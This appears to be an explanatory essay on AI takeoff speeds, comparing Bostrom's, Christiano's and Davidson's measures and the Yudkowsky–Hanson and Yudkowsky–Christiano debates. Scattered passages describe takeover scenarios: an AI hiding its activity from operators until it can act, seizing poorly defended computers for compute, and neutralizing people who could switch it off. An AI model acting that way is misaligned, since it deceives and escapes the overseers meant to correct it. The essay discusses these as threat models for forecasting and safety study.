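# How fast an AI takeoff would have to be for a sudden transition

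## What takeoff speed measures and what counts as slow

*Takeoff* means the passage from artificial intelligence (AI) of modest power to AI that transforms the world. Among people who study the subject, some expect it to last decades, many expect a few years, and a few think weeks or even days are possible. This disagreement matters most for the worry that a sudden shift in power could be complete before other people, companies or governments could respond effectively. How fast takeoff would have to be for that to happen depends on who has to respond. For example, six months is very little time for a legislature, but a fairly long time for a company whose closest competitor is six weeks behind.

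The balance between competitors is only one reason to care about speed. Tom Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report*, written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy in 2023, gives several more. A slower takeoff leaves more time between the first clear evidence of danger and the point of no return, when human decisions can no longer change the outcome. Safety researchers get longer to study systems that resemble the dangerous ones but cannot yet do great harm. Progress also has time to spread around the world, which makes it less likely that one actor gains a large enough lead to dominate everyone else. And if takeoff lasts long enough, weaker AI may have changed geopolitics before the strongest AI arrives, making plans based on today's world out of date.

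### When, how fast and how smoothly

*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) usually means AI that can do virtually all the cognitive work a human can. *Superintelligence* means AI much better than the best humans at virtually all of it. *Timelines* are estimates of how long it will take to reach a milestone like these. *Takeoff speed* is how quickly AI gets from one milestone to a much higher one, measured in calendar time. Someone can have short timelines and expect a slow takeoff, with AGI in 2028 and superintelligence in 2048, or have long timelines and expect a very fast takeoff, with AGI in 2060 and superintelligence three weeks later.

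Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, thinks this distinction now explains most of the disagreement about AI risk. A decade ago, people disagreed about whether AGI was 20 years away or more than a century away. Today even people who doubt the danger often expect AGI within five or ten years, and Cotra suspects that many of them stay calm because they expect the world to change slowly afterwards, or hardly at all. She adds that people with the shortest timelines tend to mean something weaker by "AGI" than others do. A forecaster who measures from a weaker system will report a longer takeoff than one who measures from a stronger system, even if both expect the same events.

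People can want short timelines without wanting a fast takeoff. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* argues for reaching AGI early and then moving through takeoff slowly. One of its arguments is that a year during takeoff is worth more than a year before it, so it makes sense to give up time before takeoff to gain time during it.

*Continuity* is a separate matter. Matthew Barnett's 2020 catalogue of rival meanings, *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*, uses the researcher Katja Grace's definition of a discontinuity as an advance that pushes some measure of progress well above the level expected from past progress. Grace measures the jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. If the score on some test had been rising two points a year and a new system added 20 points at once, that would be a ten-year discontinuity.

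A takeoff can be fast without a discontinuous jump. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, compares this to the face of Mount Everest, where each spot is barely higher than the spot a millimetre away but the slope is still dangerously steep to ski down.

Barnett also notes that the definition has a weakness, because "what past progress would have led one to expect" depends on which past trend you extrapolate. Technology advanced much faster between 1800 and 1900 than between 1700 and 1800. Someone extrapolating from the eighteenth century would have called the nineteenth a discontinuity, but someone who saw history as a series of ever faster growth periods might not have.

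### Bostrom's three classes

The best-known classification of takeoff speeds comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Bostrom measures the time it takes to get from roughly human-level machine intelligence to "strong superintelligence", a level "vastly greater than contemporary humanity's combined intellectual wherewithal". A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes, hours or days.

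The classes are based on how much time people would have to respond. If a takeoff lasts decades, governments have time to react, and engineers can test each slightly stronger system before building the next. If it lasts hours, nobody outside the project building the AI can do much, so the outcome depends on what happens inside the project.

*Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the chapter in question, lays out the path Bostrom has in mind. After human level comes the "crossover", where the system itself starts doing most of the work of improving the system. Later a single system matches the whole of human civilization, and strong superintelligence lies beyond that. Bostrom sums up the pace along the way in a ratio:

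rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort going into making the system smarter, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. If the effort doubles while the difficulty stays the same, progress goes twice as fast. Bostrom expects effort to grow after the system reaches human level, at first because success attracts money and people, and later because the system helps improve itself. He therefore thinks a fast or moderate takeoff is more likely than a slow one. The guide questions this because the effort going into various technologies rises all the time without any one project coming to rival the rest of the world.

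Bostrom's classes fit today's dispute badly. A takeoff that lasted three weeks would fall between "days" and "months" and so have no class. The moderate class runs from a month or so up to nearly a decade, a range of about a hundredfold, and most of the current argument takes place inside it. It includes both the classic "fast" view that Cotra describes, on which AI becomes unfathomably superhuman within months of automating its own research, and the "slow" view she describes, on which the world becomes unrecognizable within a matter of years.

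Cotton-Barratt and Ord, in a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, used nearly the same start and end points as Bostrom but only two classes, "fast" for takeoffs lasting days, weeks or months and "slow" for those lasting years or decades. Bostrom would class takeoffs of eight months and five years as moderate, while Cotton-Barratt and Ord would class the first as fast and the second as slow.

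### Christiano's output test

In 2018, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed a different kind of definition, based on world output (the total value of the goods and services the world produces) rather than the abilities of any particular machine. Takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some four-year period that ends before the first one-year doubling begins. Similarly, an eight-year doubling should come before the first two-year doubling. If the first one-year doubling comes without a four-year doubling before it, takeoff is fast.

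Even a "slow" takeoff in Christiano's sense includes at least four years in which the world economy grows, on average, more than six times as fast as it does now. Doubling over *n* years requires a yearly growth rate *g* such that (1 + *g*)ⁿ = 2. This works out to about 9% a year for eight years, 19% for four, 41% for two, and 100% for one. The world economy has lately grown at about 3% a year, which doubles it in a little under 24 years. According to the *Takeoff speeds report*, growth last topped 5% in a single year in 2006, and the five-year average last did so in 1974. Christiano has compared a slow takeoff to the Industrial Revolution run 10 to 100 times faster, which would take between 18 months and 15 years if the original took about 150 years.

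This is called slow because Christiano was arguing with people who expected the world to look fairly ordinary until shortly before one project produced something overwhelming. He expected weaker AI to have transformed the economy by then. The two sides differed less about what superintelligence would do than about what would happen before it existed, and the "slow" side expected more from AI sooner. The word is also a poor guide to how worried Christiano is. In an interview published this November (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*), he put the chance of superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year at one in three, if nobody slows down.

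The test also allows for the possibility that neither will happen. Barnett uses "no takeoff" for the view that growth never gets that high, even after AI is very capable, and names the philosopher William MacAskill as one skeptic of such growth.

Davidson turns Christiano's test into a number by taking the ratio between one doubling time and the next. If the economy doubles in 24 years, then in 8, then in 2, then in 1, the ratios are 3, 4 and 2. He calls ratios of 4 or more fast and ratios of 2 or less slow. In 2017, Christiano guessed that the ratios would be about 2.

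### Has anything faster than "slow" happened before?

A ratio can be checked against history, at least roughly. *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020), a short study by AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, uses published estimates of gross world product going back to prehistory. For each date, the study calculates how long the economy had taken to double, then checks whether it had completed an earlier doubling in no more than four times as many years.

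Before the world economy first doubled in a given number of years, it had nearly always completed a doubling over four times as many years. Researchers found two apparent exceptions. Between 4000 and 3000 BC the economy doubled in 1,000 years, having never before doubled in as few as 4,000. Between 10,000 and 4000 BC it doubled in 6,000 years, with no record of an earlier doubling within 24,000. The second exception is less certain because the records are so sparse, and the researchers had to argue for it indirectly. Just before that period, output had taken 15,000 years to grow by $0.6 billion. At that pace, the $1.8 billion needed for a doubling would have taken about 45,000 years.

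They also discuss a case that almost qualifies. Output doubled in the 300 years after 1300, and had not doubled in the 1,200 years before. But it had doubled within the 1,200 years that ended in 1200, so the case technically does not qualify. The case is also unusual because output fell between 1100 and 1300, so part of the later growth was presumably recovery.

By Christiano's test, the Industrial Revolution, the most dramatic economic change in recorded history, was either slow or close to it. Davidson's figures, from a data set by David Roodman, put the doubling time at 539 years in 1500, 223 in 1820, 83 in 1870 and 33 in 1913. The largest ratio between consecutive doubling times in that series is 2.7, between 1820 and 1870. Every ratio since 1913 has been below 2, and the doubling time in 2019 was 19 years.

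I would not put much weight on the two exceptions as evidence about AI. Nobody kept accounts in 4000 BC, so the series is guessed, and an error of a few hundred million dollars could create or remove an exception. But they do undercut the claim that a faster-than-slow takeoff would be unprecedented. The older one coincides with the beginning of farming, one of the few changes people regularly compare to advanced AI.

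### Davidson's measure, from a fifth of cognitive work to all of it

Davidson reports output figures but relies mainly on a measure of what AI can do. This measure is the time from when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to when it could readily automate 100%.

A cognitive task is any part of a job that a person could do remotely or that happens in the brain. This includes nearly all office work and much of a plumber's day, such as looking at a leak, choosing a plan and deciding what to do next. Each task is weighted by its economic value in 2020, measured as the share of all earnings that people earned doing it. "Readily" means that organizations would profit from reorganizing their work around the AI, and could do so within a year if they made it a priority. "Automate" means more than "perform". An AI that can write every kind of legal brief performs that task, but it automates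 the task only if there are enough chips to run the copies needed to replace all the lawyers who write briefs.

Davidson admits that the 20% starting point is fairly arbitrary. With a threshold of 5%, a single success such as self-driving cars could count as the start of takeoff. A threshold of 50% would be too late, because AI might already be transforming the world by then. World output is roughly $100 trillion a year and about half of it goes to labor, so automating a fifth of that labor would be worth around $10 trillion a year.

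The measure can be calculated because Davidson expresses the distance between the two points in *effective compute*, which is the computing work that goes into training a system multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. If better algorithms get ten times as much out of each operation, effective compute rises tenfold with no new chips. Davidson's best guess is that reaching 100% takes 10,000 times as much effective compute as reaching 20%, a difference of four orders of magnitude. If human investment alone added half an order of magnitude a year (a factor of about 3.2), going from 20% to 100% would take eight years. AI that helps with the research shortens that time, and Davidson's median estimate is about three years.

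The period Bostrom measures starts about where Davidson's ends. Davidson chose the earlier period because he thought people disagree more about how AI will get from useful to human-level than about what comes after. So forecasts of "three years" on one measure and "three weeks" on the other need not conflict.

The drawback of this measure is that no statistical office publishes it. Nobody can directly observe what share of the world's cognitive work AI *could* readily do, and the list of tasks keeps changing as people invent new ones. Output is much easier to track because governments already count it.

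### Why output can mislead

Davidson distinguishes the takeoff of AI capabilities from the takeoff of their impact, and either can be faster than the other. Regulation might delay the use of very capable AI for decades, so its economic impact would grow slowly even if its capabilities had advanced quickly. Or regulation might keep AI out of the economy until a system that nobody controls seizes power, in which case the impact would come all at once.

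Physical limits can also keep output from growing as fast as the supply of cognitive labor. In Davidson's growth model, even an infinite supply of cognitive labor raises output only about fourfold as long as machines, buildings and technology stay as they are, because more thinking can't replace physical work.

Experts place AI capability and its full deployment decades apart. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) cites a large survey of AI researchers whose median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047. Their median for the full automation of labor, which also requires businesses to put the machines to work, was 2116. Some of that 69-year gap must come from the wording, but not all of it, since different phrasings of the same question moved answers by only 10 to 15 years.

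Daniel Kokotajlo, who was corresponding author on the AI Impacts study, has made the most direct case against using economic output to measure takeoff speed. Advancing AI would cause both faster growth and a point of no return, but different abilities might cause each, after different delays. Selling household robots to the whole world requires factories and years of work, while neutralizing the people who could switch an AI off might require much less. Anyone who expects faster growth and the point of no return to arrive together therefore has to show that the abilities and delays match.

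Kokotajlo's historical example is European conquest. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and dominated the oceans. World economic growth didn't pick up noticeably until around 1850. For many of the conquered peoples, the outcome was settled well over a century before it would have been visible in world output. Kokotajlo concedes that the analogy is loose and that the point of no return could also come after growth accelerates. Christiano still expected growth to accelerate first, partly because companies can turn new AI into products far faster than they could earlier technologies.

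The dispute depends on those delays, and a general argument cannot settle it. But Kokotajlo needs only the weaker conclusion that, as long as the order of events is uncertain, an unremarkable growth figure is poor evidence that there is still time.

Even if nobody seizes anything, steady progress in AI can look abrupt in the output figures, because AI starts as such a small part of the economy. Suppose human output grows 3% a year, and AI output adds to it and quadruples every year. The first one-year doubling of the world economy then begins when AI produces about half as much as humans do. Over the four years before that, the economy grows by 3.6%, 5.4%, 12% and 36%, or about 67% in total. That is well short of a doubling, so the takeoff counts as fast by Christiano's test. If AI output instead triples every year, which is equally smooth growth, the economy more than doubles in the four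 years before its first one-year doubling, and the takeoff counts as slow.

The example assumes that AI only replaces human work. If people and AI produce more together than separately, the gains show up earlier and the takeoff is more likely to count as "slow". The result also depends on how statisticians value AI research, which could be AI's largest activity in those years but might hardly appear in sales.

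### "Smooth" and "sharp"

Many people in the field dislike the terms "slow" and "fast". *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* argues that newcomers take "slow" to mean superintelligence is far off, when a slow takeoff in Christiano's sense may well bring it sooner. Useful AI that arrives early and gradually helps to build its successors, and that help is missing if it arrives late and all at once. The essay proposes "smooth" and "sharp" instead, or "soft" and "hard", out of concern that policymakers will otherwise plan around a misunderstanding.

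The proposal did not settle the debate. Smoothness describes the shape of a takeoff, and several people who replied to the essay cared more about its duration. One gave the example of AI that improves steadily with training compute, where the first transformative system needs 3 × 10³³ operations and superintelligence needs 10³⁴, about three times as much. The two might arrive a year apart, which would make the takeoff smooth but very short. Another person objected that "smooth" and "gradual" sound as though ordinary people would have time to adjust. Others thought the important question was whether takeoff would happen inside one company or across many.

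The terms for takeoff speed have been confusing from the start because people have also used them to describe whether one project pulls ahead or many advance together. The economist Robin Hanson counted as a believer in slow takeoff because he expected many projects to advance together, even though he thought the economy might come to double every few months.

The most practical suggestion was to drop the labels and instead name the start, the end and the unit of time, such as a "weeks-long" or "years-long" takeoff. Forecasters have largely moved toward this approach. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) predicts dates for specific milestones, including superintelligence and the full automation of coding. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, lists several things people may be timing, including a particular capability, an effect on the physical world, the point of no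 return and a takeover that everyone can see.

### One takeoff on several clocks

An invented example shows how much depends on the choice. Suppose that events run as follows:

- On January 1, 2029, AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks.
- On October 1, 2030, senior officials in the leading countries grasp what is coming.
- On March 1, 2031, one company has an AI that it would rather rely on for research than on the world's best human researchers.
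- On July 1, 2031, AI reaches human level across the board and could readily automate all cognitive tasks.
- On July 29, 2031, it reaches strong superintelligence.
- On August 12, 2031, the world passes the point of no return, though hardly anyone notices.

The economy lags because it takes time to build factories and power plants and to get permits. World output grows 5% in 2031, 10% in 2032, 20% in 2033, 35% in 2034 and 50% in 2035, and doubles in 2036.

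| Measure | Clock starts | Clock stops | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bostrom | Human level | Strong superintelligence | 4 weeks, in none of the classes |
| Research clock | AI better than the best researchers | Strong superintelligence | About 5 months |
| Time for governments to act | Officials grasp what is coming | Point of no return | About 10 months |
| Davidson, by growth | 5% growth a year | 20% growth a year | 2 years |
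| Davidson, by tasks | 20% of cognitive tasks | 100% of cognitive tasks | 2½ years |
| Christiano | No fixed start | First one-year doubling | "Slow": output grew about 2.7-fold in 2032–2035 |

Every row describes the same events. One person could truthfully say that this takeoff lasted four weeks, and another that it lasted two and a half years. A third could call it slow, even though the point of no return had passed before the four-year doubling began. In August 2031 an economist would have seen growth of 5%, which is good but not extraordinary.

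The rows that matter for a sudden shift of power are those measuring periods that end at or before the point of no return. In this example, a government that needed two years from the day its leaders understood the problem to pass and enforce a law would have been more than a year too late. A rival company six weeks behind would have reached human-level AI on August 12, the day that doing so stopped making a difference.

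## Arguments that the decisive step could come as a jump

AI could get from human level to superintelligence in weeks if progress kept accelerating until a week of research achieved what once took years. It could also jump there if a single discovery turned a fairly weak system into an overwhelmingly powerful one. People who expect a jump tend to expect the least warning, because the years before it might look ordinary.

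The best-known advocate of this view is Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. Between June and December 2008 he argued about it with Robin Hanson on Overcoming Bias, the blog they shared, and the institute later published the exchange as a book. In 2011, at the trading firm Jane Street, they debated whether those who got ahead first in an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger share of their world than the first farmers or industrialists did of theirs.

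### An insight that wins in weeks

After the second debate, Hanson (2011), in *Debating Yudkowsky*, spelled out what would have to happen for one team to win:

1. Many powerful insights into thinking in general remain undiscovered, and a mind has to be rebuilt to use them.
2. One team finds such an insight and builds an AI around it.
3. That AI finds further insights faster than all the teams that share their results put together.
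4. It rebuilds itself around each new insight until it learns far better than the rest of the world does.
5. So although it starts out knowing almost nothing, within a few weeks it knows more than everyone else combined.

Fast chips and editable code don't count as insights here, because every team's AI would have them. The conclusion therefore depends mostly on the first premise. Yudkowsky supported it by pointing out that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, as if the tests drew on some general ability, and that the invention of science sped up progress in many unrelated fields. Hanson replied that the correlation could come from something mundane, such as brain chemistry. He thought science needed enough people talking to each other, but no change in anyone's brain.

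Hanson thought powerful insights were rare. Research on innovation finds that most of the value of innovation comes from many small improvements, and that the few innovations with wide uses usually need many small ones to support them. Older AI researchers tended to see new designs as rearrangements of old ones. Most of the field's successes had come when hardware became cheap enough to run old methods with more computing power. He expected superintelligence to get its power mainly from knowledge and computing resources, which one clever idea cannot supply.

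GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, had features that supported both Hanson's view and Yudkowsky's. OpenAI had built it mostly by adding text and computing power to a three-year-old design, the transformer, much as Hanson would have expected. But a single system learned an unusually wide range of tasks from that text, and Yudkowsky took this as evidence against Hanson.

Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) discussed many of the same arguments in a long online conversation. By then Yudkowsky was describing the missing insight as a "secret", the investor Peter Thiel's word for something knowable that few people know. An industry can spend heavily on research slightly off the right path, so that one group spends $1 billion on the right path before anyone else has spent $100 million on it. The Wright brothers and the builders of the first nuclear reactor both worked outside much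 larger efforts in transport and weapons.

Christiano agreed that a missing trick can keep an individual project from working at all. He doubted that this would often hold back the best project in a field, because that project has usually used up the easy gains. He said DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo looked like a leap because a large lab had taken over a problem where individual programmers had set the record, and even that jump equaled only a few years of progress. He also said it is hard to pull ahead when hundreds of billions of dollars are going into a technology.

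Christiano overestimated the effect of competition in at least one case. He predicted that rivals would erode Nvidia's markup on its chips, and that Nvidia's shares would do worse than those of other companies exposed to AI. Nvidia later became the most valuable company in the world. But it built its lead over many years, so the case is better evidence that leads can last than that they can appear suddenly.

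### From chimpanzees to people

Yudkowsky's favorite example of a jump is the human brain. People and chimpanzees share about 95% of their DNA, their lineages split only a few million years ago, and their brains have much the same anatomy. Yet humans have landed on the Moon, and chimpanzees have made no progress toward doing so. He concludes that a modest change in a mind's design can enormously increase its abilities, and that AI developers could find such a change by accident, as happened in evolution.

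Yudkowsky (2008), in *Hard Takeoff*, wrote that human evolution only lightly suggests a single decisive step, because a few million years is enough time for many adaptations, each making the next more useful. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on Astral Codex Ten, adds that the steps from rhesus monkey to chimpanzee and from chimpanzee to human each roughly quadrupled the number of neurons, but only the second led to spaceships. The essay also maps 500 million years of animal evolution onto the history of AI since 1955. On that scale, chimpanzees come about a year before humans, though the essay calls the comparison very forced.

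Hanson attributed the human advantage to culture. Culture brings a species little benefit until the species has accumulated enough of it. People reached that point because language let them pass on knowledge precisely, while free hands and wide ranges gave them more uses for it. Chimpanzees could neither copy people nor usefully work with them, so they gained nothing from coming second. This explanation doesn't require humans to have had a much better brain. If Hanson is right, AI has already benefited from this particular jump, since language models learn from a large part of what people have written down.

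Christiano replied that evolution selected chimpanzees for survival and reproduction, not for scientific ability, so a simple change that would have made them much better at technology could go unused for millions of years. The Astral Codex Ten essay compares this to a company that keeps improving its products but forgets to set up a sales department, then sees its sales leap when it finally does. AI companies are always looking for ways to make their systems more useful, so they should find such gains as soon as they are within reach.

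Yudkowsky answered that evolution didn't select for nuclear engineering either, yet brains shaped by chipping hand axes and outwitting neighbors turned out to be general enough for it. Minds that generalize this widely must therefore be possible, and a fairly small change to a chimpanzee-like mind must be enough to produce one.

That is good evidence that such designs exist, but much weaker evidence that a company searching for useful AI would find nothing of great value before reaching one. Yudkowsky's argument that the world would be caught by surprise depends on both claims.

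### When self-improvement sustains itself

*Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (Yudkowsky, 2008) uses the first nuclear reactor as a model for AI that improves itself. Enrico Fermi's team built the reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite, at the University of Chicago in 1942. Whether its chain reaction could sustain itself depended on *k*, the average number of further fissions that each fission causes. Every chain of fissions dies out when *k* is below 1, but the reaction grows until something stops it when *k* is above 1. Fermi had calculated that *k* would pass 1 between the pile's 56th and 57th layers.

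A similar argument applies to AI. Each improvement an AI makes to itself may enable others. If each enables fewer than one more on average, people still have to do most of the work. Once the average passes one, improvements multiply without human help. A small gain in ability could push the average past one and so start a takeoff.

Fermi's pile reached a *k* of 1.0006, meaning that each fission caused an average of 1.0006 more. At 0.9994, a single fission would have led to a total of about 1,700 before the chain died out, while at 1.0006 the total had no limit. But at a *k* of 1.0006, the reaction takes about 1,155 generations to double. It doubled every two minutes in Fermi's pile because a generation lasted only about a tenth of a second. If one round of self-improvement took an AI a week, the same *k* would double its rate of improvement every 22 years. With a *k* of 1.5, the doubling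 would take 12 days. So crossing the threshold changes whether growth continues, but the speed of growth depends on how far past the threshold the AI gets and how long each round takes.

In *Hard Takeoff*, Yudkowsky argued that self-improvement would either fizzle out or explode, because a gradual takeoff would require returns to diminish at exactly the right rate. One reader objected that compound growth can have any rate, so a gradual takeoff doesn't depend on one particular value. Another asked how Yudkowsky could rule out a six-month takeoff when he also thought no mathematics could predict a takeoff's path. He answered that human timescales are a tiny part of the range of possible speeds, so an AI's takeoff would probably be much faster or much slower. The reader replied that an AI doesn't start at a random speed. People improve it until it can take over that work, so the process is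 tied to human timescales at the start.

Christiano similarly argued in 2021 that AI will be mediocre at self-improvement before it is great at it. If some system could undergo an intelligence explosion in a day, a system from years earlier could have done so in a month, and that earlier system would have set off the takeoff. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* likewise uses "recursive self-improvement" for everything from people doing nearly all of the research to AI doing most of it.

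Yudkowsky accepted the order of events but disputed how long the mediocre stage would last. People took about 10,000 years to go from being mediocre at improving their own thinking to building simple AI, which is very short on an evolutionary timescale. The equivalent for AI might take a month, or an hour. But many earlier inventions have also helped people invent more, as someone pointed out in the discussion of Yudkowsky's post *Recursion, Magic*, and the growth rate has very rarely changed as a result.

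### Computing power waiting for an algorithm

If the world's computers are already fast enough to run a superhuman mind and only the right algorithm is missing, whoever finds that algorithm can run the mind immediately. Yudkowsky thought in 2008 that this was probably the situation. Processors then ran at about two billion steps a second, while neurons fire about 100 times a second at best.

Another version begins with an AI that is improving itself very slowly. In Yudkowsky's example, it runs on 1,000 processors and would need 50 years to make the changes it already has in mind. It then gets 10,000 times as much computing power by taking over poorly defended computers across the internet or legally renting a large number. He thought this could push its self-improvement past the threshold even if it made the AI only ten times faster. The brains of human ancestors took around five million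 years to grow fivefold, while an AI might spread onto 5,000 times as much hardware in five minutes.

A tenfold speedup only cuts 50 years to five, so the surplus would have to push the AI well past the threshold to produce a takeoff of weeks. Hanson also doubted that a surplus would build up, because methods had usually come first and become practical once hardware got cheaper, and the reverse had been rare. Christiano expected frontier companies to be spending about as much as they usefully could long before AI became decisive, which would leave little room for a sudden increase. He said his view would move toward Yudkowsky's if the world went from having spent $100 billion on AI research in its whole history to spending $1 trillion in one year.

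AI companies now compete for advanced chips, and few of those chips sit idle. A sudden gain could still come from a much more efficient algorithm, which a company could load onto machines that were running older models the day before.

### How often technologies have jumped

*Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) bases its case for continuity on the premises that someone will first build a slightly worse version of an incredibly intelligent AI, because that is easier, and that this version would affect economic growth and military power almost as much. If both are true, the world will already be changing radically when the incredibly intelligent AI arrives.

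History provides a loose test of the first premise. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, expanded until 2020) collected technologies that people suspected of having jumped. The researchers chose measures such as the weight of the largest ship and calculated how many years of progress at the earlier rate each jump equaled. They called a jump "robust" if they judged the earlier trend clear enough for the jump to stand out.

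| | 10 years or more | 100 years or more | 100 years or more, and robust |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jumps | 88 | 39 | 14 |
| Events behind them | 63 | 29 | 10 |
| Trends with at least one, out of 38 | 20 | 15 | 12 |

Twelve trends out of 38 is 32%, but the researchers chose trends that looked likely to jump, so they treat this as a rough upper limit. A separate survey, *A prior for technological discontinuities*, counted big jumps in 12 of 50 technologies and guessed that a third of these would prove large and robust. That would be 4 in 50, or 8%, which the survey said might still be too high.

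Nuclear weapons are the example that best supports Yudkowsky. Grace (2020) reports in *Discontinuous progress in history* that over about a thousand years, explosives went from half as powerful as the same weight of TNT to twice as powerful. The first atomic bombs were about 4,500 times as powerful as the same weight of TNT. Physicists had only recently discovered the energy source, the chain reaction needed a critical mass of material, and governments spent enormous sums as soon as they understood what was possible. One side of a dispute in *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* argues that the physics explains only part of the suddenness, since making enough uranium and plutonium was itself part of the progress.

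Some of the other jumps came from crossing a foreseeable threshold. Airplanes had been getting faster and flying farther since 1903, but they could not set a record for crossing the Atlantic until one could fly about 1,600 miles nonstop. The first nonstop crossing, in 1919, was about four times as fast as a crossing on the best passenger ships. Intercontinental missiles caused a similar jump in 1957, and Grace notes that someone following the speed of rockets could plausibly have predicted it.

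Jumps were much more common in the features of products, such as the size of ships, with an average of 4.6 per trend, compared with 0.7 for other trends. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship and apparently never filled its holds. The study's two AI trends, chess ratings and error rates in image recognition, had no jumps equal to ten or more years of progress, though the image trend was based on only two years of earlier data.

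All this supports Christiano's view that large jumps are unusual, especially in things people care about and work hard to improve. But a jump's size in years is a poor guide to how much power it gives anyone. The George Washington Bridge was more than a century ahead of the trend in bridge spans, and its main effect was to make it easier to drive to New Jersey. In AI, a jump far too small to be included in this study could matter a great deal. If the leading company is six weeks ahead and makes a discovery worth one year of progress, its lead becomes about ten times as long.

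### Would weaker AI change the world first?

In the 2021 conversation, Yudkowsky's main disagreement was with Christiano's second premise. He accepted that something slightly worse would precede the decisive system, perhaps by only an hour, but denied that it would have anything like the same effect.

One argument for a jump is that a small difference in ability can completely change what it makes sense for an AI to do. An AI that could hide 95% of its activity from its operators would do nothing suspicious, because it would expect them to catch it, while one that could hide everything could act. The weaker system would come first, but observers would see only good behavior from it.

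The decisive step could also come as a jump because the economy is slow to adopt new technology. Designing a vaccine already takes about a day, and most of the remaining time goes to getting permission to sell it, so an AI that could design one in an hour would hardly help. Yudkowsky expected similar delays with houses, aircraft and medicine until an AI was capable enough to get around governments. He mainly expected the economy to grow at an ordinary rate of around 5% a year, without ever reaching 3,000%, until AI killed everyone within seconds.

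Christiano expected AI to become gradually more useful in one industry after another. Around the time AI contributed as much as people did, its impact would be doubling about once a year. AI might double the speed of the whole field's research, then double it again after six months, and again after another three. Companies would build more factories, robots, solar panels and chips. Some countries might forbid this, but he thought it unlikely that all would. With trillions of dollars invested, no unknown developer could suddenly produce a decisive system.

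Whether the decisive step looks like a jump depends on whether weaker systems transform the world before the strong one arrives. If they do, governments and rival companies get years of obvious warning. If they don't, the step looks sudden from outside even when the technology has improved smoothly. In the Astral Codex Ten essay's hypothetical example, an AI's effective IQ triples every year. The rise from 5 to 15 results in a minor paper, while the rise from 66 to 200, which also takes one year, transforms society.

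Christiano accepted that a very fast takeoff would be likely if people refused to use AI to speed up AI research, or couldn't, and then one day started. According to the same essay, he gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance overall, which is high for the leading advocate of the gradual view.

Yudkowsky and Christiano had trouble finding a test of their disagreement, because Yudkowsky's view predicts nothing distinctive until very near the end. Christiano complained that Yudkowsky could not keep claiming events had surprised the other side without first saying what he expected himself. Yudkowsky did agree that a year of 10% world economic growth clearly caused by AI would look much more like the future Christiano predicted than the one he predicted.

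### Jumps since 2020

Christiano and Yudkowsky did put numbers on their disagreement about whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for high-school students, by the end of 2025. Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a prediction market, records that Christiano put the chance below 8% and Yudkowsky put it above 16%. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google each solved five of the six problems, enough for gold. OpenAI said it had used only general-purpose techniques, according to *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*.

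Yudkowsky had thought an AI gold medal at the IMO at least twice as likely as Christiano had, so the result favors his view over Christiano's by at least two to one. But it is stronger evidence of fast progress than of a jump. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) found that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve, while the sixth was much harder than anything it had managed. *OpenAI Claims IMO Gold Medal* quotes the OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei as saying that AI had gone from problems that take top human solvers about six seconds to ones that take them one minute, then ten minutes, then 100. Progress was faster than Christiano had expected, but each step was about the same size, roughly a tenfold increase.

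There have been sharper jumps on single tasks. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of proteins far better than specialists had expected, even after the first AlphaFold had surprised them. But headlines can exaggerate a jump when a contest has a pass mark, because a slight improvement can take a system from no medal to gold.

Overall capability has risen very fast since 2020, but through a long series of models, each recognizably better than the one before, with no jump within weeks comparable to the difference between a chimpanzee and a human. In 2021, for example, Christiano called OpenAI's Codex nearly useless and predicted a succession of slightly less bad coding assistants that would greatly speed up programming well before any takeover. Events have so far followed that course.

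This record is evidence against the idea that AI stays nearly useless until someone finds the missing piece. It is much weaker evidence against Yudkowsky's objection about growth. AI is now far more capable than GPT-3, but the world economy is still growing at about 3% a year, so the economic transformation that Christiano expected to come first has not yet shown up in world output.

Six years without a general jump also can't rule out an undiscovered insight. If one company finds a much better algorithm next year, it will be able to run it in enormous data centers immediately and use capable AI to develop it further. Its rivals will be able to do the same once they learn how the algorithm works.

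## How AI that does AI research could compress years into months or weeks

A takeoff could happen in weeks even without the discovery of a missing insight, if AI did the research and each ordinary improvement brought the next one sooner.

The process starts when an AI company sets copies of its best model to work on improving *software*, which means everything in an AI system except the chips, including training methods, data, code and the tools around the finished model. Some of their findings let the company run the same model with less computing power, so the same chips can run more copies. Other findings go into a better model, whose copies do better research. Both kinds give the company more research capacity without buying more chips, and it uses that capacity for the next round of research. If this makes AI progress keep accelerating, the result is a *software intelligence explosion*.

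Researchers usually hold the number of chips fixed in their models, although companies will keep buying chips. They do this because chip factories take years to build, while a company can use better software almost immediately.

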